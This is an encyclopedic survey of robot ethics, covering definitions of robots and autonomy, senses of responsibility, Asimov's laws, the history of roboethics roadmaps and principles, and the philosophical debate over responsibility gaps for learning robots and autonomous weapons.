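# Open problems in robot ethics

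## What robot ethics covers and the concepts it relies on

Robot ethics is the study of the moral questions raised by making and using robots, including machines that weld cars, carry parcels along pavements, lift patients, drive on public roads and fight in wars. Its questions include how people should design these machines, what limits they should set on them, and who has to answer when one of them hurts somebody. The field's founders called it roboethics in the early 2000s. Most of its concepts come from older parts of philosophy and law, and several have everyday names with more than one meaning, especially "autonomy" and "responsibility".

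### What counts as a robot

*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a 2023 seminar for roboticists, computer scientists, social scientists and philosophers, acknowledges that no definition of a robot is universally accepted. As its working definition, it uses the one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standard ISO 8373, *Robotics* (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". An actuator is a motor or other power mechanism that produces movement. The standard defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without human intervention. A draft of the next edition, circulated to ISO members for comment, keeps both definitions word for word.

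A chatbot, voice assistant or image-recognition program is therefore not a robot, however capable, because it has no moving body. Araiza-Illan and colleagues also exclude machines that move but only follow preprogrammed instructions without adjusting to their surroundings, such as 3D printers. This second exclusion is hard to apply consistently. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) points out that typical factory robots also follow a script with very little sensing, and ISO's separate entry for "industrial robot" requires the arm to be reprogrammable but does not mention autonomy. A robot does not have to look human. A self-driving car is a robot, and machines that look like people make up a tiny share of all robots.

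Many questions in robot ethics differ from those about software because robots have bodies. A delivery robot shares the pavement with people who never agreed to its presence, including unaccompanied children, parents with pushchairs and people who walk with difficulty, and it can knock them down. People can delete an app they no longer want, but a robot takes up space even when switched off. People also tend to treat a machine that moves by itself towards a goal as something like a social being. Araiza-Illan and colleagues see these as reasons to look beyond the software, whether the robot contains a lot of AI or none.

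Autonomy in ISO's sense comes in degrees. At one end of the range is teleoperation, in which a person at a distance controls the robot's motion in real time, as in bomb disposal, underwater inspection and some surgery. The other end is what ISO's draft edition, *Robotics* (2025), calls autonomous mode, in which the robot carries out its assigned mission with no direct human intervention. In semi-autonomous mode, which falls between the two, the program and the person determine the motion together. The person's steering may override the program, or the program may override the person to avoid a collision. Someone can therefore be at the controls when a robot does harm without having determined the movement that caused it.

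Strictly, a remotely operated arm with no autonomy falls outside the definition of a robot. ISO classes it as a "robotic device", though the draft also describes teleoperation as the control of a robot. Writers on robot ethics seldom make this distinction. Araiza-Illan and colleagues include teleoperated machines in the spectrum, and much of the debate about military robots concerns aircraft that people fly remotely.

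Autonomy in ISO's sense does not involve free will. Philosophers who call a person autonomous usually mean that the person can choose which goals to pursue. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round the furniture is autonomous in ISO's sense, even though it did not choose cleaning as its goal.

### Three questions under one name

*What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) opens with the question of whom a robot should obey when two people give it conflicting orders. It could obey its owner, the more powerful person, the one with the more ethical request, the one it likes better, or whichever one's order serves its own interests. The paper then separates three inquiries that people confuse when they speak of ethics in robotics.

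One question in robot ethics is how people should build and use robots. Here, people are the moral agents, meaning they can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it, and robots are equipment. Examples include whether a hospital should let a machine lift its patients and what a household robot should be allowed to record.

Another question is how a robot's own choices could meet moral standards. Machine ethics is the attempt to build robots whose choices do, and it does not presuppose that the robot is a moral agent. Asaro describes a series of steps toward moral agency. A robot has "moral significance" if its choices carry moral weight, even if it makes them at random. It has "moral intelligence" if its designers have it assign values to outcomes or follow principles, and "dynamic moral intelligence" if it can also learn new ethical lessons. Full moral agency is a further step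 and might require consciousness, self-awareness or the ability to feel pain. Asaro warns against ascribing it to robots too early, because people could then escape responsibility for what they do through them.

The remaining question is whether people owe robots anything. Philosophers discuss this as whether a robot could be a moral patient, a being that can be wronged and is owed consideration for its own sake. Someone who smashes a neighbour's robot wrongs the neighbour, but philosophers disagree about whether the act could ever wrong the robot. A being can be a moral patient without being a moral agent. Dogs feel pain, and most people think it wrong to hurt them for fun, but nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase.

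Asaro treats all three as parts of one problem, which is how to distribute moral responsibility in systems made up of people and machines. They may be less closely connected than that, since a lawyer can work out who should pay for a crash without any view on whether robots have interests. But the inquiries affect one another. If a robot were a moral agent, its makers would bear less of the responsibility, and the robot would presumably have claims of its own.

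The field's terms have changed more than its questions. In *Roboethics*, a 2011 editorial in an engineering magazine, Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos reserved "roboethics" for the human ethics of making and using robots. They treated "robot ethics" as another name for machine ethics, the code of conduct that designers put into the machine. They proposed a third term, "robot's ethics", for the morality of a hypothetical robot with a conscience and freedom of choice, an idea they called speculative. Five years earlier, Asaro had used "robot ethics" for the entire field, and that broad sense is now common. Papers from that period may therefore use "robot ethics" to refer to different subjects.

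### Responsibility and liability

People use "responsible" in at least four senses, and an ordinary accident is enough to show how they differ. A woman comes home to find her parked car badly damaged, and a neighbour tells her that he drove into it. The legal philosopher Antony Duff analyses a similar case in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009).

The neighbour is causally responsible because his driving into the car helped cause the damage. This is true whether he was drunk, was distracted or had a mechanical failure, so causal responsibility alone does not show whether he was at fault.

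Moral responsibility makes someone a proper target for blame or praise. Philosophers often analyse it in terms of control and knowledge. If the neighbour looked after his car conscientiously and the steering suddenly failed, he is not to blame because he lacked control, but he is to blame if he was not paying attention. If he steered into the other car on purpose because it was the only way to avoid a small boy who had run into the road, he had both control and knowledge but escapes blame because he did the right thing. Duff adds that avoiding a snail would probably not justify hitting the car.

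The owner can demand an explanation from the neighbour before she knows which of these stories is true. She would be right to criticise him if he shrugged and walked off, even if he turned out to have a perfect excuse. Duff calls this first stage answerability, meaning that the neighbour has to explain what happened. He becomes open to blame only if the explanation fails. In debates about robots, the usual word for being open to blame is "culpability". Duff calls it "liability", but most writers on robots keep that word for the duty to pay. Morally, people have to answer even for harm they did by innocent accident. A driver left unconscious by an unforeseeable fit does not have to answer for the harm, because he can deny that he did anything at all.

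Role responsibility consists of the duties that go with a position. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter on whether AI undermines responsibility, gives the examples of parents, who are responsible for their children's safety, and teachers, who are responsible for their pupils'. In the case of the parked car, the neighbour had a duty to keep his vehicle roadworthy, and a mechanic who had serviced the steering had a duty to do it properly. Such duties exist before anything goes wrong. Someone who neglects them is open to blame, so role responsibility brings moral responsibility with it. Moral responsibility requires causal responsibility, provided that "causal" is defined broadly enough to include someone who only gave an order.

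Finally, legal liability is the duty to compensate the owner, and someone can be liable without being to blame. If the steering failed because of a manufacturing defect, the maker may have to pay even though the neighbour did nothing wrong. Asaro observes that courts can already make companies pay for harm caused by poor design or substandard manufacture, including harm caused by mass-produced robots. Criminal law differs because a conviction condemns a person as well as penalising them. It can be narrower than morality. Carelessly damaging someone else's property is blameworthy, but in English law it is not criminal damage, which requires intention, knowledge or recklessness. Criminal law can also be wider than morality. Duff cites an offence of polluting water that a person can commit without knowing, or being able to know, that the pollution is happening.

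If a delivery robot had made the dent instead of the neighbour, the robot would be causally responsible. The role responsibilities would stay with people, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that they become more demanding, because developers who cannot predict exactly what a machine will decide have to think harder about what it might do. A court could order a company to pay, but moral responsibility is harder to assign. Blaming the robot would be pointless, according to the same chapter, because nothing people say or do to today's machines can affect them the way punishment or indignation affects a person. If no human had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame either, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

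Asaro's practical advice is to begin with the law, since judges regularly settle questions of responsibility without an agreed moral theory. This is sensible for deciding compensation, but the car's owner may still want to know whether anyone did wrong, even after an insurer has paid her.

### Moral theories and open questions

Discussions of robot ethics draw mainly on three families of moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) introduces them with the case of a person who obviously needs help. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and would point out that helping does the most good. Deontologists judge acts by moral rules, and would cite one such as the rule to treat others as you would like them to treat you. Virtue ethicists focus on character, and would say that helping is charitable or benevolent.

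All three agree about this case. They can disagree when, for instance, the only way to save ten people is to sacrifice one, and philosophers have not resolved such disagreements in centuries of debate. A person in that position can decide on the spot which considerations to follow, or follow none. A robot's designers have to choose a scheme beforehand and build it in, or at least choose how the robot will learn one.

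A question in robot ethics may stay open because people disagree about morality, but also for other reasons. Müller proposes a strict test: a problem belongs to ethics only if people do not readily know what the right thing to do is. By this test, the use of robots to kill is not in itself an ethical problem, but whether such killing is permissible in particular circumstances is. The test is useful because it keeps technical problems from being mistaken for moral ones, but it is too narrow for the field as practised. Araiza-Illan and colleagues end their roadmap with long lists of gaps, many of which involve little dispute about right and wrong. They sort the gaps by urgency and, for most of them, by who should fill them, but the gaps can also be sorted by what is missing.

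Some questions in robot ethics are open because facts are missing. Researchers do not yet have good ways to find out how dealing with a robot harms people other than through physical injury. The roadmap calls for testbeds that would let specialists in human–robot interaction, psychologists and ethicists assess such harms together with users. It is also unclear how to measure trust in a robot, or whether anyone can measure it directly. Experiments and accident records could in principle answer such questions.

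Other questions lack an agreed moral standard. Robots in a warehouse may be safer for the staff if sensors track where everyone is, but the staff may not want their managers to see the tracking data. Researchers can measure how many injuries the tracking prevents, but that won't settle how much privacy preventing them is worth. The roadmap assigns conflicts between values to regulators and policy experts, with help from engineers, social scientists, philosophers and citizens. Of the twelve gaps it marks as more urgent, value conflicts are the only one where it predicts progress only in the long term.

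In a third group of problems, the standard is clear enough, but an institution to apply it is missing. A robot vacuum cleaner once filmed a person using the bathroom, and people at the robot company spread the footage on social media. Few people would defend this, but it is hard to find a body that takes reports of such conduct and has the power to act on them. Araiza-Illan and colleagues want legislators, regulators and the profession itself to provide for such reports, but they leave open what an international agency for responsible robotics would do. Müller explains that legal rights to privacy are not enough, because the injured person has to identify the right company, prove what it did, find a court that accepts the case and then get the decision enforced.

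A single accident can raise all three kinds of question. The factual question is whether the delivery robot detected the parked car, which its logs may show. The moral question is how much damage to property the robot should risk to spare a pedestrian a bruise. The institutional question is whether the car's owner can force the company to hand over the logs. More experiments will not resolve the moral question, and a new regulator would have little to enforce until someone resolves it.

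## How the field began and what it first listed as unsolved, 1942 to 2011

The best-known rules for robots come from science fiction. Isaac Asimov, who had tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, worked them out with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940. They first appeared in Asimov's short story *Runaround* (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

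Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as a thought experiment in which an author sets rules and works out their consequences. His reason was practical, since he thought the laws still influenced roboticists and software developers, if only subconsciously. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager.

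### Asimov's laws as a specification

In *Runaround*, two engineers send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool in a hazardous area. The order is weak, and Speedy has an unusually strong Third Law. As the robot approaches the pool, the danger increases until the drive to stay away exactly balances the drive to obey, and Speedy circles the pool at that distance. According to the plot summary on Fandom, a reader-written encyclopedia, one of the engineers ends the loop by walking into the lethal heat. The First Law then outweighs the other laws, and Speedy rescues the engineer.

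Speedy should never have got stuck under the laws as worded, because the Second Law outranks the Third. But in the story the laws work as forces of adjustable strength, so a strong Third Law can counteract a weak order. A strict ranking would prevent the circling, but then a robot would have to destroy itself whenever anybody told it to. Asimov's later novels avoid this by having robots question such orders. A programmer given only the text of the laws would not know which design to build.

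The terms in the laws are also open to interpretation. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot that can read minds counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. Clarke notes that a manufacturer could define "human being" by skin colour or accent, and a robot with that definition could injure everyone else without breaking the First Law. A robot can also do harm without knowing it. In one story, a man has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another serve it, and the person who drinks it dies. The laws also do not settle Asaro's question of whom a robot should obey, since any passer-by can countermand the owner.

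Clarke tried to repair the laws by writing down what the stories take for granted. The additions require a robot to carry out its programmed duties and obey robots placed above it, and forbid it to help build any robot that is exempt from the laws. Another rule, which takes priority over all the others, forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions. Clarke found that the longer list made the old problems worse and created new ones, and concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots.

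Asimov's stories show that his laws of robotics are a poor specification, but another set might do better, particularly for a machine with one narrow job. Asimov needed the laws to go wrong, and he was grateful for their ambiguity because it kept supplying him with plots. Clarke's practical advice was to treat the laws as guidance for the people who design, test and maintain robots, and to decide in advance who is legally responsible for harm.

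Some buyers would not want Asimov's laws even if they worked. Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* points out that the military wants robots that can kill, that refuse orders from most people and that do not care about their own survival.

### Which moral theory could a robot run on?

In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a paper for a 1991 workshop, the computer scientist James Gips called Asimov's rules "laws for slaves". He wanted robots to behave more like ethical people, and went through the main families of moral theory to see which of them a programmer could use.

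A consequentialist robot would need to describe its situation, list its possible actions, predict the result of each and score those results. Gips writes the score as ∑ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the happiness or well-being of person i and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. For example, a household robot might have an hour to spend either working only for its owner or dividing its time between the owner and a neighbour. The first option is worth 5 to the owner and nothing to the neighbour, and the second is worth 2 to the owner and 4 to the neighbour. With equal weights, dividing the hour scores higher, 6 to 5. If the owner counts double, working only for the owner scores higher, 10 to 8.

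The arithmetic is easy, but somebody must first make a moral choice about how much weight to give each person. Classical utilitarians weight everyone equally. Others give more weight to people who are badly off, and most people probably give more to those they know. The programmer must also decide who counts at all, and Gips asks about fetuses, whales and robots. Even then, nobody knows how to measure one person's happiness in units that can be added to another's.

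Gips thought rules more promising and considered ten proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, among them "Don't cause pain" and "Keep your promise". Like Asimov's laws, these rules can conflict, for instance when keeping a promise would cause someone pain. Gert allows a person to break a rule if an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing it. Gips found this reasonable but hard to program, because the program would have to contain that person's judgment. Virtue ethics looked like a better match for neural networks, because Aristotle held that people become just by practising just acts, and neural networks also learn through training.

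Gips observed that a robot could live by utilitarianism all day, which hardly any person could do. A government might release thousands of robot saints to help people, but Gips was unsure people would like the result and suggested that such a machine might serve better as an adviser. Gips left open which ethical theories could be the basis for programs, whether a robot could ever count as ethical, and whether trying to build one would teach people anything about their own ethics.

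### Sanremo, 2004

Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at Italy's National Research Council in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) wrote that nuclear physics and genetic engineering had faced their ethical consequences only under the pressure of troubling events, and that robotics had a chance to start earlier.

The name became official at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held in Sanremo in January 2004. Veruggio's Scuola di Robotica organised it with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome, and invited philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists as well as robot scientists. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui identified three attitudes in the two days of debate. Some participants regarded their work as purely technical and saw no moral responsibility in it. Others wanted robots to respect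 current social values, for example by helping elderly people. A third group worried about long-term effects such as the gap between rich and poor countries, and asked whether rich countries should develop robotics differently.

The symposium did not settle these differences, but Veruggio and colleagues credit it with proposing a technical committee on roboethics. The Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineering association, set up the committee the same year. The mood was more cheerful at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, in February 2004, where participants signed a declaration that the next generation of robots would be partners to human beings and contribute to a safe and peaceful society.

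### The 2006 roadmap

In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a project to list the field's ethical problems systematically. The participants met in Genoa for almost a week in early 2006. The result, Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), drew on more than 50 contributors from the sciences and humanities. It covers the following ten years and describes itself as a first, incomplete list, without answers. It sorts robots into eight types and lists the benefits, problems and recommendations for each. The table shows a selection.

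| Type of robot | Problems expected | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Unpredictable behaviour, job losses, emotional attachment, use to control people | Black-box recorders, identification numbers, ways to limit autonomy |
| Industrial robots | Job losses, technical failures | Retraining and welfare policies |
| Home robots and intelligent houses | Loss of privacy, addiction, unclear liability | New safety standards, checks on the mental health of lonely users |
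| Networked robots | Hacking, unpredictable teams, unclear liability | New standards for fault tolerance |
| Outdoor robots, including road vehicles | Over-exploitation of the planet, conversion of civilian robots to military use | Research on environmental effects |
| Health-care robots | Cost, potentially fatal breakdowns | Joint committees with bioethicists |
| Military robots | Unpredictable behaviour, unclear liability, strain on soldiers | Public debate, working groups on international rules |
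| Educational and entertainment robots | Children confusing real and artificial, attachment to sexual robots | Psychologists to monitor effects on children |

The roadmap lists unpredictable behaviour under four of the eight types, and the difficulty of assigning liability for "misbehaviours or crimes" under three. It links unpredictability to learning, since a robot that changes with experience may act in ways its designers did not foresee.

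The contributors considered it premature to discuss consciousness, free will or emotions in robots, so they did not ask whether people owe robots respect or rights. They also chose to leave out the robot's own ethics and dealt only with the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. Veruggio, in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper on the project, gives the ten-year horizon as a reason for both decisions. He considered military robots and implants more urgent, and thought nobody could build ethics into control systems until roboethics was established in society.

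The roadmap does not stay within the second boundary. It lists unemotional behaviour that is "potentially more ethical than humans" among the benefits of military robots. That is a claim about how the robot itself would choose, and nobody can assess it without discussing the robot's ethics.

The roadmap also states that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet faced dramatic situations. This is hard to reconcile with Veruggio's own paper from the year before, which mentions "intelligent" weapons that kill people. The claim may have been true of robots in homes and hospitals.

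### British principles and Sullins's ten questions

In September 2010 two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science to draft rules for robotics. The group published the rules online in 2011 and in print in Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), *Principles of robotics*. It rejected Asimov's laws partly because no robot can know all the ways a person might come to harm. Its main objection was that the laws address robots as if they were people, when the law should bind the humans who design and use robots.

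All five principles treat robots as tools or products. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. People are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including on privacy. Robots should be safe and secure, like other products. Their makers should not use an illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users. And it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The group suggested a register like the British one for cars, so that an injured person would know where to start. It also deleted a phrase that would have let owners build in "self-defence", such as electric shocks against thieves.

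The first principle's exception for national security exempts most military robots. The commentary on the responsibility principle says that if a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame", but a register can only show who has to answer or pay, not who was at fault. In a commentary summarised in the University of Oxford's *Principles of Robotics*, the philosopher Paula Boddington made the related point that if people alone are responsible, someone still has to work out how their responsibility changes when a robot takes over a person's work.

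The same year the principles went online, the American philosopher John Sullins published a list of ten open questions in roboethics. He called military robots by far the most important subject. Thousands of robotic weapons were already in service, and he asked whether engineers could program the laws of war into them, whether the weapons would make it too easy for politicians to start wars, and whether a human would always take part in the decision to kill. The list appeared in his introduction to a journal issue on robots and war, which may have influenced the ranking.

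Sullins considered blame one of the field's biggest puzzles. People might use robots to escape blame for their own bad behaviour, as Asaro had already warned. If a robotic car runs down a pedestrian while its passenger is asleep, is the passenger guilty of manslaughter or only a bystander? Sullins also listed self-driving cars as a separate topic. He expected most of the issues they raised to be legal, but asked whether people could trust a car with decisions about their families' lives.

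Three of the questions concerned closeness between people and robots. Sullins asked whether a robot that acts like a friend is one, whether sex robots would be more than an expensive illusion, and what kind of society hands the care of its children and old people to machines. He also raised privacy concerns about household robots, whose records of family life might end up in a divorce case. Surgical robots would need more attention from medical ethicists, especially when the surgeon is thousands of miles away. Environmental robotics covered both the waste robots create and the forests and oceans they could monitor.

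The remaining question was how a robot could recognise an ethically charged situation, and which ethical system it should then apply. The 2006 roadmap had put this question aside. Sullins thought it was theoretical for the time being, because people still controlled most working robots remotely. He advised the field to pay more attention to how remote control affects the operator's moral thinking.

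### How the 2006 forecast turned out

The roadmap was right about military robots, which were in wide use within five years. It was also right about liability. Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report in *Ethical principles of robotics* that by early 2017 members of the European Parliament were backing proposals that could lead to new laws on insurance for robots and a code of conduct for engineers. The roadmap's call for standards was partly met in 2016, when BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, incorporated the five principles, though the standard was only a guide. The roadmap had also recommended that every commercial robot carry an identification number, but the British principles included this only as a suggestion for debate.

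The roadmap was most clearly wrong about humanoids. It put them first and predicted that they would spread rapidly into many settings, but the robots that reached homes and workplaces in those ten years mostly looked nothing like people. It also included self-driving vehicles among outdoor robots, but the problems it listed for that group overlooked crashes and who should be responsible for them. Sullins was already asking about both five years later.

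Both excluded subjects came back within the decade. Alan Winfield, who helped write the British principles, had written in 2011 that robots cannot be ethical. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he said he had completely changed his mind and argued that a minimally ethical robot was possible. According to Wikipedia's *Machine ethics*, the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million in 2014 for university research on machine ethics in autonomous robots.

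Legal debates reopened the question of robots' status. In April 2016, at a workshop in Sheffield to review the British principles, participants argued over whether a robot could ever be more than a machine or tool, and agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending. The proposals before the European Parliament included a category of "electronic persons" for some autonomous robots. Companies are legal persons without being conscious, so lawmakers could debate such a category without waiting for a robot that has feelings. The roadmap had reasonably placed conscious robots more than ten years away, but it had treated the question of robots' status as one that could wait equally long.

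## Whether anyone is responsible when a learning robot does harm, from 2004

Before the 2006 roadmap warned about robots that learn, Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argued that when a machine has learned its behaviour in use, it may be unjust to hold anyone responsible for the harm it does. Philosophers have tried to refute, narrow or rename that conclusion ever since.

### A robot dog learns to gallop

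Sony had been selling a robot dog called AIBO since 1999. Matthias imagines an advanced version that adjusts how it walks to improve its performance. By experimenting, it learns that galloping makes its battery last longer, because there is less friction with the ground. Nobody programmed it to gallop. While running around the flat, it collides with a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the child's parents for turning the robot on, or nobody.

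The parents have the best claim to an explanation, but they are also the robot's operators, so they are at fault under any theory in which the operator is at fault.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had control over what caused it.
2. A person has control over a machine only if they can predict what it will do and decide accordingly.
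3. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns in use can predict what it will do.
4. Therefore neither is responsible for harm that results from what the machine has learned.

Matthias bases the link between control and responsibility on how people already treat machines. An operating manual tells the operator what a machine will do, which transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the maker to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

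The claim about prediction rests on how programmers build learning systems. In a conventional program, they write every instruction and can find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and observe what it does. A machine that uses reinforcement learning improves by trial and error and keeps learning while it works, so testing never really finishes. Matthias describes sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the lifts should learn to wait there, and afterwards they should learn to stop. They will make mistakes as they learn, and one of them may leave an executive waiting for half an hour and make him miss an important meeting. A better programmer could not have removed these mistakes, because the system learns by making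 them. Mathematicians might prove that waiting times will eventually reach an optimum, but that does not settle who is responsible for one missed meeting.

Accidents without a culprit are not new, and Matthias gives an example that involves no learning. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm and loses it in a hole because signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Matthias would tell the child's parents much the same. He worries that such cases will multiply as people come to depend on learning machines, which he thinks they cannot do without.

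That last claim is plausible for traffic control or medical diagnosis, but not for a toy. Sony could sell the dog with a fixed gait, and if it chooses to leave the learning switched on, the general effect is predictable. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings.

The claim about prediction is also ambiguous. Nobody at the company could have predicted that this dog would gallop that afternoon, but anyone could have predicted that a machine running around a flat might eventually run into a child. Much of the later debate is about which kind of prediction responsibility requires.

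### The programmer, the officer and the machine

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies the problem to war. In its example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly and has reasons for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers, but these reasons do not justify the killing. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an aircraft does it.

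The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they told the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. A weapon that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

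Sparrow argues that the more a weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer who ordered the mission. The officer looks like a better candidate for responsibility because armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. For Sparrow, that comparison fails once a weapon chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it.

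The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if it makes sense to punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or give it electric shocks. These would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that people could pity, and if people would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, and there would be no point in sending it to die in place of human soldiers.

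The weapon therefore resembles a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape the commander's control but too immature to bear the blame. Unlike Matthias, Sparrow also argues that it is wrong to fight with weapons when typically nobody can be responsible for their killings. In his view, armies that do so treat their enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

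Much of this argument does not apply to the robot dog. The premise about enemies belongs to the ethics of war, and families put up with some accidents at home that are nobody's fault. Sparrow also means a stronger kind of autonomy than the ISO definition requires. His weapon acts on something like beliefs, desires and values of its own, and can revise its beliefs. The dog only finds a new way, galloping, to reach a goal its makers gave it. When a machine has little autonomy, Sparrow thinks that if anyone is responsible, it is whoever put the machine in a position to do harm, which here could be the company or the parents. On his account there may be no responsibility gap in the flat, although the parents' demand to know why it happened is as reasonable as that of a dead soldier's relatives.

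### Setting a standard, or signing for the blame

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, agree that there can be killings for which nobody is fully responsible. They cite the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed in 1993, and assume that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But they think Sparrow is wrong about child soldiers. They have no doubt that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central and eastern Africa, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to a person or robot that is not competent to do it. The adults need not predict each killing to be responsible, since they know what is likely to happen.

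Simpson and Müller do accept another gap in responsibility, which they explain with a bridge. Its designers have to make it reliable under specified conditions, for example in temperatures between −20 and +50 °C, for a hundred years and with vehicles of up to 5 tons. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and if a 7-ton truck brings it down, the driver is to blame. But nobody is to blame for any deaths if the bridge collapses after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, and building for such rain would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

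For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets its standard. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in a thousand, only data from many patients can show whether it stays within that limit. The company that sells the drug may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates even if it did nothing blameworthy.

Simpson and Müller apply the same scheme to armed robots. An army may use them only if civilians on the other side then face a lower risk of being unjustly killed than when only humans fight, and that risk must also be as low as is technologically feasible. They borrow an example to show why lowering the total number of deaths is not enough. Suppose 20 million people each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts everyone's risk to 1 in a million, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another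 cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, which leaves 1 + 10 = 11. Simpson and Müller object to the second policy, despite its lower expected death toll, because it endangers some people for the sake of the rest. They would accept a policy that helps some people more than others, provided it raises nobody's risk and no more equal policy does as well.

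This lets the child's parents ask the company what standard the toy had to meet and whether it met it. If a reasonable standard would have included an indoor speed limit and the dog had none, the company is to blame, or a regulator who neglected to require one. If the dog met every reasonable requirement, nobody is to blame, though the company may still have to pay compensation. It is difficult to choose what to compare the dog with. r₁ has an obvious meaning in war, where civilians are already in danger from human soldiers, but not for the toy, since a child without a robot dog runs no risk from robot dogs. The company would presumably compare its product with a live dog, which can also knock a child over, and the parents might compare it with having no pet.

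Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that the scheme comes close to assuming what is in dispute. People know roughly what reasonable care means for bridges, but lawyers are debating whether people can set such a standard for learning machines. They also fear that "as low as technologically feasible" leaves a moral decision to engineers. They point out that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying exclusively on doctors' opinions about what doctors ought to do.

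Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply very differently, accepting nearly everything Sparrow says. They agree that the programmers and the machine are not to blame, and that it would be unfair to single out the officer afterwards. They propose that a president or general sign a "blank check" beforehand, accepting the blame and punishment for whatever the robots do as a condition of holding office. They compare this to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the conduct of the officers below even when nothing the captain did led to it. If nobody will sign, they say, the robots should stay in storage. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons, and they suggest surveying serving officers about whether they would sign, since the answers might be enough to stop the weapons' development.

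The proposal drops the premise that responsibility requires control and bases responsibility on consent instead. Signing an agreement would certainly establish who must answer for the harm and pay for it, but it is less clear that signing can make a person culpable. A mother who agrees to go to prison if her adult son robs a bank does not become guilty of the robbery if he commits one. Unlike the mother, the general sent the robots out, and may deserve blame for that if the risk was unreasonable. But the blame would then be for recklessness, and the signature would add little to it.

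In the case of the robot dog, the company's chief executive could sign. A toy company would probably prefer to put the clause in its terms of sale, and the child's parents would then sign it without realizing. Champagne and Tonkens could reply that they require informed and unforced consent, which few people give when they set up a toy.

### Wanting someone to punish

All these replies look for a person who deserves the blame. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher asked what happens when people want to punish someone but no one deserves the blame. He thought earlier writers had treated two problems as one. The first is that victims may get no compensation, because negligence law ordinarily requires that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. Lawmakers can address this by making companies pay regardless of fault or by setting up public insurance funds.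 The second problem, which he called the retribution gap, is harder to solve with money.

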